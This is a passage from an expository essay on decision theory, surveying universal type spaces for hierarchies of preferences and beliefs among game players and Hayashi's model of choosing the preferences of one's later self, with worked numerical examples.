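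Arvanitis and colleagues use this version to prove their first theorem, that F has a *canonical* fixed point, meaning one that is both the smallest solution (an initial algebra) and the largest (a terminal coalgebra). The smallest and largest solutions differed for procedures made of actions and checks and for Pivato's orders, but here the shrinking makes them coincide.

We can build the fixed point by starting with a single point and applying F repeatedly. A single point can have any utility from 0 to 1, so the first round gives the interval [0, 1]. The second gives all functions from [0, 1] to [0, 1] with slopes of at most λ, and so on.

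Although the fixed point is a terminal coalgebra, it doesn't accommodate every model as Pivato's universal structure does. In the category that the theorem uses, a model's map from types to utility functions must be part of an embedding-retraction pair. This excludes every finite model with more than one type, such as the model whose two types are the violinist and the cellist. Mixing their utility functions in varying proportions gives a continuous path from one function to the other. A retraction would have to map this path to a continuous path from one musician to the other, but the model has no types between them.

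### What happens to the outcomes

Arvanitis and colleagues note that the fixed point is the same whatever outcomes we start with. For example, an agent choosing a drink and an agent choosing a career have the same universal space. This follows from the shrinking, but it also means that a type in U has preferences only about types. Pivato's equation, by contrast, keeps the space of outcomes at every stage.

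With only one outcome, Pivato's universal structure has a single type, whereas U has infinitely many, which ultimately differ in their level of utility. In the first round, the constants 0.2 and 0.9 are different points, although both describe an agent with nothing to choose between. The second round ranks these constants, and later rounds build on those rankings.

Such levels have no meaning in von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theory. If we counted utility functions that differ by a constant as the same, the first round and every later round would have one point, and the universal space would have a single type, as Pivato's does.

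Rankings of lotteries alone can't provide a measure of how satisfied someone is. One would need such a measure to reply that levels represent satisfaction and that it is sensible to prefer being a contented person to being a discontented one.

Scale causes a similar problem. Suppose two utility functions both give water 0, but one gives coffee 0.4 and the other gives it 0.2. They rank every lottery the same way, but they are different points of F({coffee, water}), at distance 0.2. With λ = 1/2, a second-order utility function can assign them values that differ by up to 0.1, so an agent could prefer one to the other even though they represent the same preference.

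Merging all the rescaled versions of a function would be hard, because the merged point would be at distance 0 from total indifference. Schenone's final topology had the same problem.

The loss of outcomes has a simpler remedy. We can keep a fixed space of outcomes X and replace F(T) with F(T × X), as Pivato does for orders. Because X doesn't change with T, the functor still shrinks distances between maps by a factor of λ, and the same theorem gives a fixed point. With coffee and water as the outcomes, a first-round type gives each drink a utility, and the two utilities differ by at most λ. Even if we ignore levels, their difference can still distinguish someone who prefers coffee from someone who prefers water.

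### Sets of utilities

An agent with a single utility function can compare any two options. To allow for incomplete preferences, Arvanitis and colleagues replace that function with a multi-utility, a nonempty compact set of λ-Lipschitz utility functions. The agent ranks one option above another only if every function in the set does.

Suppose someone is choosing between a job in the city and a job in the country, and could also end up with no job. All three outcomes are at distance 1 from one another, and λ is 1/2. She has two utility functions:

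| | City job | Country job | No job |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| u₂ | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |

Both functions rank each job above no job, but they order the two jobs differently, so she leaves the jobs unranked. The sizes of the utilities still matter when there is risk. She might have to choose between the city job for certain and a lottery that gives her the country job with probability p and otherwise no job. Under u₁, the city job is always better, since 0.4 is more than 0.2p. Under u₂, it is better only if 0.2 is more than 0.4p. She therefore prefers the city job if p is less than 1/2 and can't rank the two options if p is more than 1/2.

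The distance between two sets of utility functions is their Hausdorff distance. An agent whose only utility function is u₁ is at distance 0.2 from this agent, because u₂ differs from u₁ by 0.2 on each job.

Their second theorem is that the functor for sets of utilities also has a canonical fixed point. The proof needs only one more step. If every function in a set moves by at most some distance, the set moves by at most that distance, so taking sets doesn't undo the shrinking. A type in this universal space is a set of utility functions over types, so it can express a higher-order conflict, such as being unable to say whether it is better to love the city or the country.

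When the outcomes are amounts of money, some sets of utility functions represent familiar rankings. For example, the set of all permitted utility functions that never fall as the amount rises represents what economists call *first-order stochastic dominance*. One lottery dominates another in this sense if every function in the set ranks it at least as high. We can't require every function to rank it strictly higher, because the set includes constant functions, which never rank one lottery strictly above another. A coin toss between €0 and €100 is at least as good as one between €0 and €80 according to every function in the set, and better according to some. The functions disagree about whether the first toss is better than €50 for certain, because some represent agents who dislike risk and others agents who like it.

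Different sets can represent the same preference. Adding the average of u₁ and u₂, which gives 0.3 to each job, to the jobseeker's set doesn't change her preference, because the average agrees with u₁ and u₂ whenever they agree with each other. But the new set is 0.1 away from the old one, and another type could rank the two sets differently. Allowing only convex sets, which contain all such averages, would remove this duplication but not the duplication due to level and scale.

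Arvanitis and colleagues also describe the functions in a set as plausible candidates for the utility of someone who is unsure which is her own. This uncertainty differs from an incomplete preference. If the jobseeker thought that u₁ and u₂ were equally likely to be her true utility function, she could use their average, and would be indifferent between the jobs. A small pay rise in the city would then make her prefer the city job, but it would not if her preference were incomplete and represented by the set.

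An economist may sometimes want a single utility function anyway, and the working paper suggests selecting a representative from each set where this is justified. No continuous rule can always select a *member* of the set. If we plot u₁ and u₂ as points, with the utility of the city job on one axis and the utility of the country job on the other, and gradually rotate both points around their midpoint, they change places after half a turn. A continuous rule that began by selecting u₁ would follow that point as it moves and end by selecting u₂, although the set is the same as at the start.

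We could instead take the highest utility that any member gives to each outcome, which does vary continuously. For the jobseeker, this gives 0.4 to each job and 0 to having no job. It makes her indifferent between the city and the country, though neither of her own utility functions does.

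## Hierarchies of preferences among players in a game

In a game, what one player should do depends on what the others want, because their preferences help determine what they will do. Suppose Ida sells coffee and Joe sells cakes at an outdoor market, and each must decide tonight whether to set up a stall tomorrow. Joe's payoff from a stall is 1 if the weather is dry and 0 if it rains, and his payoff from staying at home is 0.4. Ida's payoff is 0.3 if she stays at home and 0 if she sets up a stall and it rains. If she sets up a stall and the weather is dry, her payoff is 1 if Joe comes too but only 0.2 if he doesn't, because few people buy coffee without cake.

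Ida has to predict what Joe will do, which depends on how he feels about taking a chance on the weather. If Joe's cakes also sold better next to a coffee stall, he would have to predict what Ida would do, which would depend on what she believes about his preferences. She would then have to consider what he believes she believes about them, and so on without end.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Game theorists first solved this problem for players who maximise expected utility and know each other's utility functions. In that case, Ida only needs to know what Joe believes. Her *first-order belief* assigns a probability to each state of nature, here dry weather and rain. Her *second-order belief* assigns probabilities to combinations of a state of nature and one of Joe's possible first-order beliefs, and so on.

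In 1967 and 1968, John Harsanyi proposed replacing these endless lists with types. Each of Ida's types has a single probability distribution over the states of nature and Joe's types, and each of Joe's types has one over the states and Ida's types. From these distributions we can work out every player's beliefs of every order.

Harsanyi left open whether every sensible list of beliefs comes from some type. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir proved in 1985 that it does if the states of nature form a compact Hausdorff space and the list is *coherent*, meaning that each belief agrees with the one below it wherever they overlap. For example, if Ida's first-order belief gives dry weather a probability of 0.5, her second-order probabilities for dry weather must also add up to 0.5. Each of Ida's coherent lists determines exactly one probability distribution over the states of nature and Joe's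 coherent lists. The lists can therefore serve as types and form a universal type space.

Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel used a different construction in 1993. They started with all lists, kept the coherent ones, then kept those on which a player is certain that the other player is coherent, and so on. In *Three Essays on Epistemic Game Theory*, De Vito (2010) showed that the two constructions are equivalent and extended them to non-compact Hausdorff spaces.

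### Preferences over acts

These models assume that players act on a single probability for each event, and some people don't. Suppose Joe distrusts the forecast and thinks the probability of dry weather could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. He values each option by its lowest expected payoff over this range. A bet that pays 1 in dry weather is worth 0.3 to him, and so is a bet that pays 1 if it rains. He would value the same bet on a fair coin at 0.5. No single probability of dry weather can explain these values, because either dry weather or rain must have a probability of at least 0.5. Daniel Ellsberg made preferences of this kind famous in 1961.

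In *"Beliefs about Beliefs" without Probabilities*, Epstein and Wang (1996) built a hierarchy of preferences instead of beliefs to allow for players who do not maximise expected utility. They also had a methodological reason. Mertens and Zamir's model assumes that everyone maximises expected utility, so it cannot represent a player who doubts that another player does.

Epstein and Wang's players rank *acts*, which in their model are functions that give a payoff from 0 to 1 in each state. They call a complete and transitive preference over acts *regular* if it meets four conditions:

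1. For each act, there is exactly one sure payoff that the player likes equally well.
2. If one act pays at least as much as another in every state, she likes it at least as well.
3. She values each act at the limit of what she would give for certain simpler acts that never pay more. These have finitely many payoffs, and the states where they pay at least a given amount form a closed set.
4. She values each of these simpler acts at the limit of what she would give for acts that never pay less. These also have finitely many payoffs, and the states where they pay more than a given amount form an open set.

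Because of the first condition, we can represent a regular preference by a function u that maps each act to its equivalent sure payoff. This fixes the scale of u, so we avoid the rescaled copies that complicated Arvanitis and colleagues' spaces of utility functions.

With two states, an act is a pair of payoffs (x, y), and the last two conditions always hold. A regular preference is then any function u for which u(x, x) = x and u never falls when a payoff rises. Here are two examples:

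- An *even-handed* player gives both states probability ½, so u(x, y) = (x + y)/2.
- A *cautious* player, like Joe, has u(x, y) = 0.3 × (the larger payoff) + 0.7 × (the smaller payoff).

The function doesn't have to be continuous. For example, a player might value an act at its larger payoff if both payoffs are at least ½, and at its smaller payoff otherwise. If one payoff is 1 and the other rises to ½, the value of the act jumps from just under ½ to 1.

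Epstein and Wang prove that if the states form a compact Hausdorff space, then the regular preferences over acts on those states do too. With two states, this is true because both conditions on u still hold when we take limits act by act. By contrast, continuous complete preferences over exam scores did not form a compact space. Epstein and Wang can require completeness because they allow discontinuous preferences and use sure payoffs to measure the value of acts.

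### Two levels for Ida and Joe

Let Q(S) be the set of regular preferences over acts on a set of states S. At the first level, the states are S₁ = {dry, rain}. Suppose Ida is even-handed and Joe is cautious. Joe values a stall at 0.3, so he stays at home for a payoff of 0.4. If he were even-handed, he would value the stall at 0.5 and come to the market.

At the second level, the states are S₂ = S₁ × Q(S₁), so each state combines the weather with the other player's first-level preference. Suppose Ida thinks that Joe is either even-handed or cautious, with these probabilities:

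| State | Probability | Ida's payoff from a stall | Her payoff at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, Joe even-handed | 0.4 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Dry, Joe cautious | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Rain, Joe even-handed | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Rain, Joe cautious | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |

If she ranks acts by expected payoff, a stall is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.42 to her, so she sets one up. More generally, if b is the probability that Joe is even-handed, a stall is worth 0.1 + 0.4b, which is more than 0.3 if b is more than ½.

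Now suppose Ida thinks b could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8 and considers only the worst case. The stall is then worth 0.18, so she stays home. Her second-level preference has changed, but her first-level preference is the same as before because she still gives dry weather a probability of ½.

Joe's second-level preference ranks acts that depend on the weather and on Ida's first-level preference. Epstein and Wang define certainty without probabilities. A player is certain of an event if she is indifferent between any two acts that have the same payoffs whenever the event occurs. They call this knowledge, although the player may be wrong. If Joe is certain that Ida is even-handed, he ignores an act's payoffs in the cases where she is cautious and applies his cautious rule to the two payoffs he could get if she is even-handed.

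To know whether Ida will come, Joe needs to consider her second-level preference as well as her first-level preference, because the first-level preference is compatible with either decision. The set of states at the third level is therefore S₃ = S₂ × Q(S₂).

### From a list of preferences to a type

A full description of Ida is an endless list (u₁, u₂, u₃, …), with uₙ in Q(Sₙ). The list is coherent if, for every n and every act f on Sₙ,

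uₙ₊₁(f) = uₙ(f).

On the left, f is an act on Sₙ₊₁ whose payoff doesn't depend on the added information. For example, a bet that pays 1 in dry weather is worth 0.5 to Ida at the first level and 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 at the second. If she gave the four states in the table probabilities of 0.6, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, the bet would be worth 0.7 at the second level, and her list would not be coherent.

This is the simple kind of consistency that Pivato's hierarchical model couldn't use.

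Epstein and Wang then construct the type space in three steps, where Ω is the set of states of nature:

1. Let T₀ be the set of all lists and T₁ the set of coherent ones. They prove that each coherent list determines exactly one regular preference over acts on Ω × T₀. An act of this kind can depend on Joe's whole list, and the regularity conditions ensure that Ida's preferences at finite levels determine its value.
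2. Ida might still think that Joe's list is incoherent. They therefore let T₂ contain the coherent lists on which a player is certain that the other's list is in T₁, let T₃ contain those on which she is certain that it is in T₂, and so on.
3. The type space T contains the lists that belong to every one of these sets. Because the sets are compact and nonempty, and each contains the next, T is nonempty too.

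The result is that, up to relabelling,

T = Q(Ω × T).

A type is a regular preference over acts that depend on nature and the other player's type, and every such preference belongs to exactly one type. The finite levels of the hierarchy are enough to construct the type space T, whereas Lipman's decision procedures generally required infinite ordinals.

In this larger space, "everyone maximises expected utility" describes a subset of the types. To find it, we fix a utility function for payoffs and keep the types that maximise its expected value. Of these, we keep the types that are certain that the other player also does so, and so on. The remaining types match those of Mertens and Zamir.

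According to *Universal interactive preferences* (Ganguli, Heifetz and Lee, 2016), Yi-Chun Chen proved in 2010 that every other type space of this kind maps into Epstein and Wang's in exactly one way that preserves preferences. This result, which Epstein and Wang had not shown, makes their space universal in the same sense as Pivato's.

### Finitely many acts at each level

Epstein and Wang's players can compare any two acts, and all of them prefer higher payoffs. *Subjective expected utility in games* (Di Tillio, 2008) drops both assumptions. Preferences only have to be transitive and rank each act as at least as good as itself. The outcomes can be anything, so Ida might prefer coffee to tea while Joe prefers tea or can't compare them. In exchange, Di Tillio assumes finitely many outcomes, states of nature and strategies.

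Every level of the hierarchy is then finite, though the levels grow quickly. With two outcomes and two states of nature, there are 4 acts, which a player can rank in 355 ways if we allow ties and incomparable acts. If we leave her own preferences out of the states, the second level has 2 × 355 = 710 states and 2⁷¹⁰ acts, a number with 214 digits.

Each act in Di Tillio's model depends on only finitely many levels, so a coherent list determines every comparison without any regularity conditions. The same was true of Pivato's continuous preferences when there were finitely many outcomes. But the event that Ida is certain of something, certain that Joe is certain of it, and so on depends on infinitely many levels. Di Tillio extends the preferences to acts that depend on events like this, and shows that only one extension satisfies a further continuity condition.

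In the working-paper version, *Subjective Expected Utility in Games* (2006), Di Tillio argues that one could in principle discover a player's entire hierarchy by asking a series of questions, each with finitely many answers. The second level has 2⁷¹⁰ acts, so nobody could do this in practice, but the questions would be simpler than in Epstein and Wang's model.

The working paper also connects the hierarchy to Leonard Savage's axioms for expected utility, one of which requires infinitely many states. Decision theorists often meet this requirement by adding an infinite series of coin tosses. Di Tillio doesn't need to add them, because the other player might have any of infinitely many hierarchies. But if Ida's preferences satisfy the axiom, she can't be certain which hierarchy Joe has, or even that it belongs to some particular finite set.

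### Lists that no type can have

Mertens and Zamir needed a topology on the states of nature to show that every coherent list of beliefs belongs to a type. Aviad Heifetz and Dov Samet proved in 1999 that without such regularity assumptions, some coherent lists belong to no type in any type space.

In a simpler example, someone is certain that an unknown whole number is greater than 1, greater than 2, and so on. Any finite number of these opinions are consistent, but together they give probability 0 to every whole number, and the probabilities have to add up to 1. In a compact space, the sequence 1, 2, 3, … would have a limit, and she could assign all the probability to it. Similarly, the levels in Heifetz and Samet's list are consistent with one another, but no single probability distribution agrees with all of them.

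In the working paper *Conditional Beliefs and Higher-Order Preferences*, Lee (2013) found such a list for players with lexicographic preferences. Each player has a finite sequence of probability distributions and compares acts by their expected payoffs under the first, using each later distribution only to break ties left by the earlier ones.

Lee's example uses an infinite sequence of descriptions of Joe, a₁, a₂, a₃, …. Each aₙ₊₁ agrees with aₙ at the first n levels of detail but differs at the next. When Ida compares acts at level n, she first considers what they yield if aₙ is true, then if aₙ₋₁ is true, and so on down to a₁. Her preferences are coherent because every act at level n yields the same outcome under aₙ₊₁ as under aₙ, so adding aₙ₊₁ at the next level doesn't change how she ranks acts from level n.

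However, she needs n different distributions at level n. Any type has some fixed number of distributions, say N, so it can't represent her preferences at level N + 1. Lee points out that game theorists may need lists like this to explain why players would repeatedly rule out weakly dominated strategies, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

Heifetz and Samet had already avoided the problem in 1998 by collecting only the lists that occur in at least one type space, rather than every coherent list. They proved that this collection is itself a universal type space. De Vito later showed that it consists of the lists that satisfy a stronger coherence condition and common certainty of that condition.

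Ganguli and colleagues extend this method to preferences, without a topology on the states of nature. They require a finite or countable list of functions to represent each preference. Each function must be continuous, meaning that if the payoffs of a sequence of acts converge in every state, the function's values for those acts converge too. Such a list can represent a lexicographic preference, even when the list is infinite and has no most important entry. Because many lists can represent the same preference, Ganguli and colleagues finally group together types that have the same preferences at every level.

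They describe their conditions as more general than Epstein and Wang's, but each approach covers preferences that the other excludes. Suppose the state is a number from 0 to 1, and a player judges each act by its worst payoff. She considers an act worthless if it pays 0 at a single number and 1 everywhere else. Her preference is regular, so Epstein and Wang's model includes it.

No countable list of continuous functions can represent it, though. For each act of this kind, some function on the list would have to give the act a different value from a sure payoff of 1. There are uncountably many such acts, so one function would have to give infinitely many of them values that differ from the sure payoff's by at least some fixed amount. But any sequence of different acts of this kind converges to the sure payoff in every state, so the function's values would have to converge to its value for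 the sure payoff, which contradicts the fixed difference.

These constructions require some kind of continuity. Heifetz and Samet showed in another paper from 1998 that there is no universal space for models that record only which events players know.

### Sets of beliefs and choices from menus

*Hierarchies of ambiguous beliefs* (Ahn, 2007) still builds the hierarchy from beliefs, but gives a player a compact set of them at each level instead of a single belief. For example, a player's first-level set might contain every probability of dry weather from 0.3 to 0.7. If coherence is common knowledge, each type corresponds to a compact set of probability distributions over nature and the other players' types, and the resulting type space is universal.

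These sets resemble the multi-utilities in Arvanitis and colleagues' model, but they contain probabilities rather than utilities. A set alone doesn't determine what a player will do. Joe stays at home if he uses the worst probability in his set, but if he uses the best one, his stall is worth 0.7 and he comes to the market. If he requires the same ranking under every probability, he can't rank the two options. Ida needs to know his rule as well as his set of beliefs, and an Epstein–Wang preference reflects both.

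A set can also contain information that makes no difference to Joe's choices. If he considered only the probabilities 0.3 and 0.7 and none in between, his worst-case values would be the same, but he would be a different type.

*Choice Structures in Games* (Galeazzi and Marti 2023) replaces preferences with *choice functions*. A choice function specifies which acts a player is willing to choose from each finite menu of acts. The paper illustrates this with a game in which Ida chooses a row and Joe chooses a column. Each cell lists Ida's payoff first and Joe's second.

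| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 3, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **C** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **D** | 1, 2 | 2, 3 |

If both players maximise expected utility, and this is common knowledge, Ida chooses A and Joe chooses left. Whatever probabilities she gives to Joe's options, either A or C is better than both B and D. Joe wants to choose right only if she might choose D, so he chooses left, and A is her best reply.

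The prediction changes if Ida and Joe judge their options by the worst case. If Ida has no idea what Joe will do, she could get 0 from A or B but at least 1 from C or D, so D is as good as C. Joe might then expect her to choose D and choose the right-hand column himself. Six outcomes are now possible, with Ida choosing A, C or D and Joe choosing either column.

Now suppose Ida wants to minimise regret, the difference between her payoff and the best payoff she could have got, given what Joe did. She thinks the probability that he will choose right is somewhere from 0.25 to 1, and considers the highest expected regret for each option:

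| Option | Regret if left, right | Highest expected regret | Regret if left, right, without A | Highest expected regret without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 3 | 3 | | |
| B | 2, 3 | 3 | 0, 3 | 3 |
| C | 4, 0 | 3 | 2, 0 | 1.5 |
| D | 4, 1 | 3.25 | 2, 1 | 1.75 |

Ida is willing to choose A, B or C from the full menu, but only C if A is unavailable. No preference order can represent these choices, because if no option on the full menu is preferred to B, none is preferred to B after A is removed. The standard by which Ida judges an option depends on the rest of the menu, as the reference does in Ji's model.

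Galeazzi and Marti construct hierarchies of choice functions level by level, as before, and prove that a universal structure exists without topological assumptions. In this structure, Ida can also be unsure whether Joe minimises regret or maximises expected utility. The structure includes a copy of Di Tillio's universal structure if the preferences in Di Tillio's are restricted to those without ties between different acts. Without this restriction, some different preferences would give the same choice function, because if a player is indifferent between two acts or can't compare them, she is willing to choose either.

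### Depending on preferences and caring about them

Pivato considers these hierarchies essentially unrelated to his own model, because the players rank acts that depend on other people's preferences and don't rank the preferences themselves. The two equations for the type space look similar:

- Pivato: T = P(T × X)
- Epstein and Wang: T = Q(Ω × T)

P(T × X) contains rankings of type-outcome pairs, whereas Q(Ω × T) contains rankings of functions that give a payoff for each combination of a state of nature and a type.

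Suppose a parent wants her son to enjoy the piano but thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that he wants to practise. She would rather have a bet that pays €100 if he doesn't want to than one that pays €100 if he does. This ranking reflects what she thinks he wants, not what she would like him to want. Under Epstein and Wang's regularity conditions, a sure payoff of ½ is worth ½ to her whatever her son's type is, and she can't reveal which type she would rather he had by comparing acts.

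Ida cares about Joe's preferences only because they affect whether he comes to the market. She would be just as happy if Joe were cautious but came anyway.

A modeller can still make the parent care about her son's preferences. In the games that Epstein and Wang describe, a player's payoff can depend directly on the other players' types, so the parent's payoff could be higher if her son wants to practise. However, the modeller decides this when setting up the game, and it is not part of the parent's type. The type space therefore doesn't include all the ways she might care about her son's preferences. The son also can't be unsure how much she cares, unless the modeller adds this to the states of nature. Pivato's types, by contrast, do differ in how a player cares about other players' preferences.

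Epstein and Wang come closer to Pivato when they suggest applying their construction to one person who is unsure of her own preferences. T then contains her own possible types, and she ranks acts whose payoffs depend on which type she turns out to be. For example, a smoker who doesn't know how strong her craving will be tomorrow might prefer to keep her options open. David Kreps modelled this kind of preference for flexibility in 1979. But the smoker is trying to predict her type, whereas an agent in Pivato's model can compare the types she might become and may be able to choose among them.

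Epstein and Wang's construction is mathematically closer to Pivato's than Pivato's description suggests. Both build types level by level and then take a limit, and both need a theorem showing that the finite levels determine a preference over the limit. Epstein and Wang use regularity for this, and Pivato uses continuity.

Some decisions involve both kinds of preference. The music student doesn't know whether the course will make her like Bartók, and she cares about the answer for its own sake. We could model her by letting the outcomes of acts contain types, so that each type ranks functions from Ω × T to T × X. This would make the construction harder, because types would appear in both the states and the outcomes. A map between type spaces carries outcomes forward but acts that depend on types backward. Embedding-retraction pairs, which Arvanitis and colleagues used for utility functions,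 might help because they have maps in both directions.

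## Choosing the preferences of one's later self in Hayashi's model

The music student who finds Bartók ugly has to decide whether a course that may change her mind is worth the fee. The economist Takashi Hayashi sees a puzzle in decisions like hers. If she dislikes complex music, a life full of it looks bad to her now, so she seems to have no reason to pay for the course. If she already likes it, she has no taste to acquire. The same puzzle arises for an impatient man who pays to become patient, since he will then save more than he now thinks he should.

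Hayashi answers that the student's present self cares about the welfare of her later self. She believes she will be happier once she loves Bartók, and she wants that self to have that happiness. He developed this idea in a September 2024 working paper, which the *Journal of Economic Theory* published in 2026, according to the University of Glasgow's *Professor Takashi Hayashi* page.

### Starting from the last period

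The model runs from period 0 to a last period, T. The self in period T has no successor, so she ranks only what she can consume. The self in period T − 1 ranks triples (c, z′, θ′), where c is her own consumption, z′ is the life that begins next period, and θ′ is the preference she gives her next self. These triples are the possible lives from period T − 1 on, and they are part of what the self in period T − 2 ranks.

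The definition isn't circular, because each set of preferences is defined before it is used to define the next set of lives. A self with ten periods still to come has preferences of the eleventh order, but no self has preferences of every order.

Suppose the student has two periods left and listens to either pop or Bartók in each. Her last self has three possible preferences, counting indifference, so there are 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 possible lives. With ties allowed, she could rank these 12 lives in 28,091,567,595 ways. Hayashi's two axioms allow only 67,247 of these rankings.

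*Current consumption separability* requires that what she consumes today doesn't affect how she ranks pairs of a future life and a future preference. If she would rather become a Bartók lover when she listens to pop today, she must also prefer this when she listens to Bartók today. The condition excludes a smoker who wants to become an abstainer on days when she has smoked and feels guilty, but not on other days.

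*Dynamic consistency* requires that, once the agent has fixed her next self's preference, she ranks that self's possible lives as that self will. If she gives her next self a love of Bartók, she wants that self to hear Bartók. This is the strong form of coherence that ruled out the ascetic who cultivates a craving in order to resist it.

Hayashi also requires the preferences available in each period to form a closed set in the hyperspace, so that the set is compact. If there are finitely many things to consume, the set can contain every complete and transitive preference over them. With a continuous range of consumption, the modeller has to choose a smaller family, because preferences like those of the student who only wants to pass her exam have a limit that isn't transitive.

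### From the axioms to an equation

Hayashi's theorem is that preferences built in this way have utility functions of the form

U(c, z′, θ′) = W(c, φ(U′(z′))),

where U′ is the next self's utility function. W combines today's consumption with the value of the future, and φ converts the next self's welfare into a value for the present self. Both W and φ depend on the present self's preference, θ, and φ also depends on θ′.

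The proof has three steps:

1. By a theorem of Gérard Debreu, each continuous preference over lives has a continuous utility function.
2. By separability, the present self ranks futures in the same way whatever she consumes today. We can therefore summarise each future by one number, which W combines with c.
3. By dynamic consistency, if we hold θ′ fixed, this number ranks lives in the same order as U′. It is therefore an increasing function of U′, and that function is φ.

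Hayashi describes the present self's altruism as non-paternalistic in one way and paternalistic in another. The present self wants her successor to have whatever the successor likes best, but she decides how much the successor's welfare counts and uses that weight to choose what the successor will like.

So far the lives are fixed sequences. To model decisions, Hayashi defines a choice problem B as a set of triples (c, B′, θ′), where B′ is the choice problem that the next self will face. Let V(B) be the utility of the best life the present self can get from B, and V′(B′) the next self's counterpart. Then

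V(B) = max W(c, φ(V′(B′))),

where the maximum is over all the triples in B. This is a *Bellman equation*, which breaks a long plan into a choice for today and the value of behaving optimally from tomorrow on. It works here because W and φ are increasing, so the life that the next self picks from B′ is also the one the present self would have picked for her. The present self only has to compare today's options, and she doesn't need to bind her successor to a plan.

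### What is a patient successor worth?

Suppose a self discounts her successor's welfare by a factor of 0.5, and can raise the successor's own discount factor, θ′, from 0.5 to 0.9. The successor will have utility 5 in her own period and 10 in the next. The successor's lifetime utility is 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 10 if she is impatient and 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14 if she is patient.

If φ leaves these numbers alone, patience adds 4 to the successor's welfare, which is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2 units of utility today. But other choices of φ also satisfy the axioms:

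| What φ does | Impatient successor | Patient successor | Value today of making her patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves utility unchanged | 10 | 14 | +2 |
| Multiplies it by 1 − θ′ | 5 | 1.4 | −1.8 |
| Divides it by 1 + θ′ | 6.67 | 7.37 | +0.35 |

The successor would behave the same way in all three rows. Only the present self's attitude to her differs, and that attitude determines whether patience is worth acquiring.

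If we leave utility unchanged, the result depends on where we put the zero. Suppose we subtract 20 from the utility of each period, so that the successor gets −15 and then −10. Her lifetime utility is −20 if she is impatient and −24 if she is patient, so patience makes her worse off. Yet the subtraction would not change any consumption decision made by a self with a fixed discount factor. Dividing by 1 + θ′ avoids the problem because it gives a weighted average of the two periods' utilities, which the subtraction lowers by 20 whatever the value of θ′.

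Hayashi acknowledges that an outside observer cannot separate φ from the scale of the next self's utility. If the present self pays up to 2 units for patience, we can rule out the other two rows, provided we already know that the successor's lifetime utility is 10 if she is impatient and 14 if she is patient. Suppose we instead measure the patient successor's utility on a scale half as large, so that it is 7, and let φ double it. Every choice stays the same, but this description makes the patient successor worse off than the impatient one, not better off, and says that the present self favours patience.

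This weakens his solution to the puzzle about music. The student may take the course because she expects to be happier, as he suggests. She may also take it because she admires people who love Bartók, without expecting to enjoy her life more than she does now. Both motives can lead to the same choices and the same equation.

### Investing in patience and taste

In his applications, Hayashi assumes that φ leaves utility unchanged and that time never ends. For patience, the Bellman equation becomes

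V(a, θ) = max {u(c) + θV(a′, θ′)},

where a is the person's wealth, θ is her discount factor, and u(c) is her utility from consumption in one period. She chooses today's consumption, tomorrow's wealth and tomorrow's discount factor from the combinations that she can afford, and spending more today usually leaves less for the other two.

The theorem does not cover endless lives, because it builds the preferences backwards from a last period. Hayashi uses the discount factor as a label for the whole preference, much as Pivato's types are labels. Under standard conditions, the equation has exactly one solution by Banach's fixed-point theorem, because all the discount factors lie below some number less than 1. The missing result is a proof that every preference over endless lives that satisfies the axioms has this form.

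Where zero lies on the utility scale also matters more in an endless life. If a person gets utility 5 in every period, her lifetime utility is 5/(1 − 0.5) = 10 with a discount factor of 0.5 and 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 with a factor of 0.9. If she gets −5 in every period, the totals are −10 and −50, and she should be willing to give something up to become less patient.

In a 2020 article, Hayashi showed that investment in patience can make small initial differences in wealth or patience grow. A person who starts with enough of both invests in becoming more patient, then saves more, which makes further investment in patience worthwhile. A person who starts with too little lets her patience decay, and her savings fall too. Someone with less initial wealth needs more initial patience to avoid this decline.

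For taste, he adds a special good, such as Bartók recitals, whose utility v(θ, x) depends on the amount x and on the person's acquired taste θ. The equation is

V(a, θ) = max {u(c) + v(θ, x) + βV(a′, θ′)},

with a fixed discount factor β. Because c is an ordinary good whose utility never changes, we can use it to put a price on a taste. Suppose the course would raise the student's utility from next period on by a total of 2, and β is 0.5, so that it is worth 1 today. If she has €100 to spend and u(c) = √c, she would pay up to €19, because √100 − √81 = 1.

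Economists usually explain acquired tastes by letting past consumption directly change the utility of present consumption, as in the theory of rational addiction that Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy published in 1988. In Hayashi's model, by contrast, listening to Bartók today can make it easier to give the next self a taste for his music, but it doesn't change how the present self ranks the possible futures. The two theories can describe much of the same behaviour, but only Hayashi's includes a preference about which taste to have.

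### Successive selves who disagree

Dynamic consistency makes the student judge her later concerts entirely through her later self's ears. In reality, she may keep some of her present opinion that the music is ugly. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, model people who choose their next *worldview* and give weight to both their present and their anticipated worldviews when they judge future experiences. If λ is the weight on the present worldview, a future experience x is worth

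(1 − λ) × (its utility under the future worldview) + λ × (its utility under the present one).

A high λ represents an inflexible mindset. Suppose a pop lover values pop concerts at 6 and recitals at 0, while a Bartók lover values pop concerts at 2 and recitals at 10. If the student keeps her love of pop, each later concert is worth 6 to her present self. If she becomes a Bartók lover, each recital is worth 10(1 − λ) to her present self. She changes her taste if λ is less than 0.4.

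A temporary policy can have a permanent effect on a less flexible student. With λ = 0.5, she would keep her love of pop, because 6 is more than 5. Suppose her college bans pop concerts for some years. If she keeps her taste, she gets nothing from music until the ban ends, and then only 1 unit more per concert than she would as a Bartók lover. In their online appendix, Bernheim and colleagues prove that in cases like this, a long enough ban makes her switch at once. She stays a Bartók lover after the ban ends.

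People can also hold mixtures of worldviews, and may drift into a life that their earlier selves would not have chosen. Consider a careerist who could become easygoing:

| | Working late | Going home |
|---|---|---|
| **Careerist worldview** | 4 | 0 |
| **Easygoing worldview** | 6 | 8 |

The easygoing worldview makes her happier whatever she does, but it would also make her go home, which she now thinks is worthless. Ideally, she would become easygoing enough to enjoy working late more, but would still choose to work late. Working late remains her best choice as long as the careerist worldview has a weight of at least 1/3, but a self with that weight would go on to become entirely easygoing.

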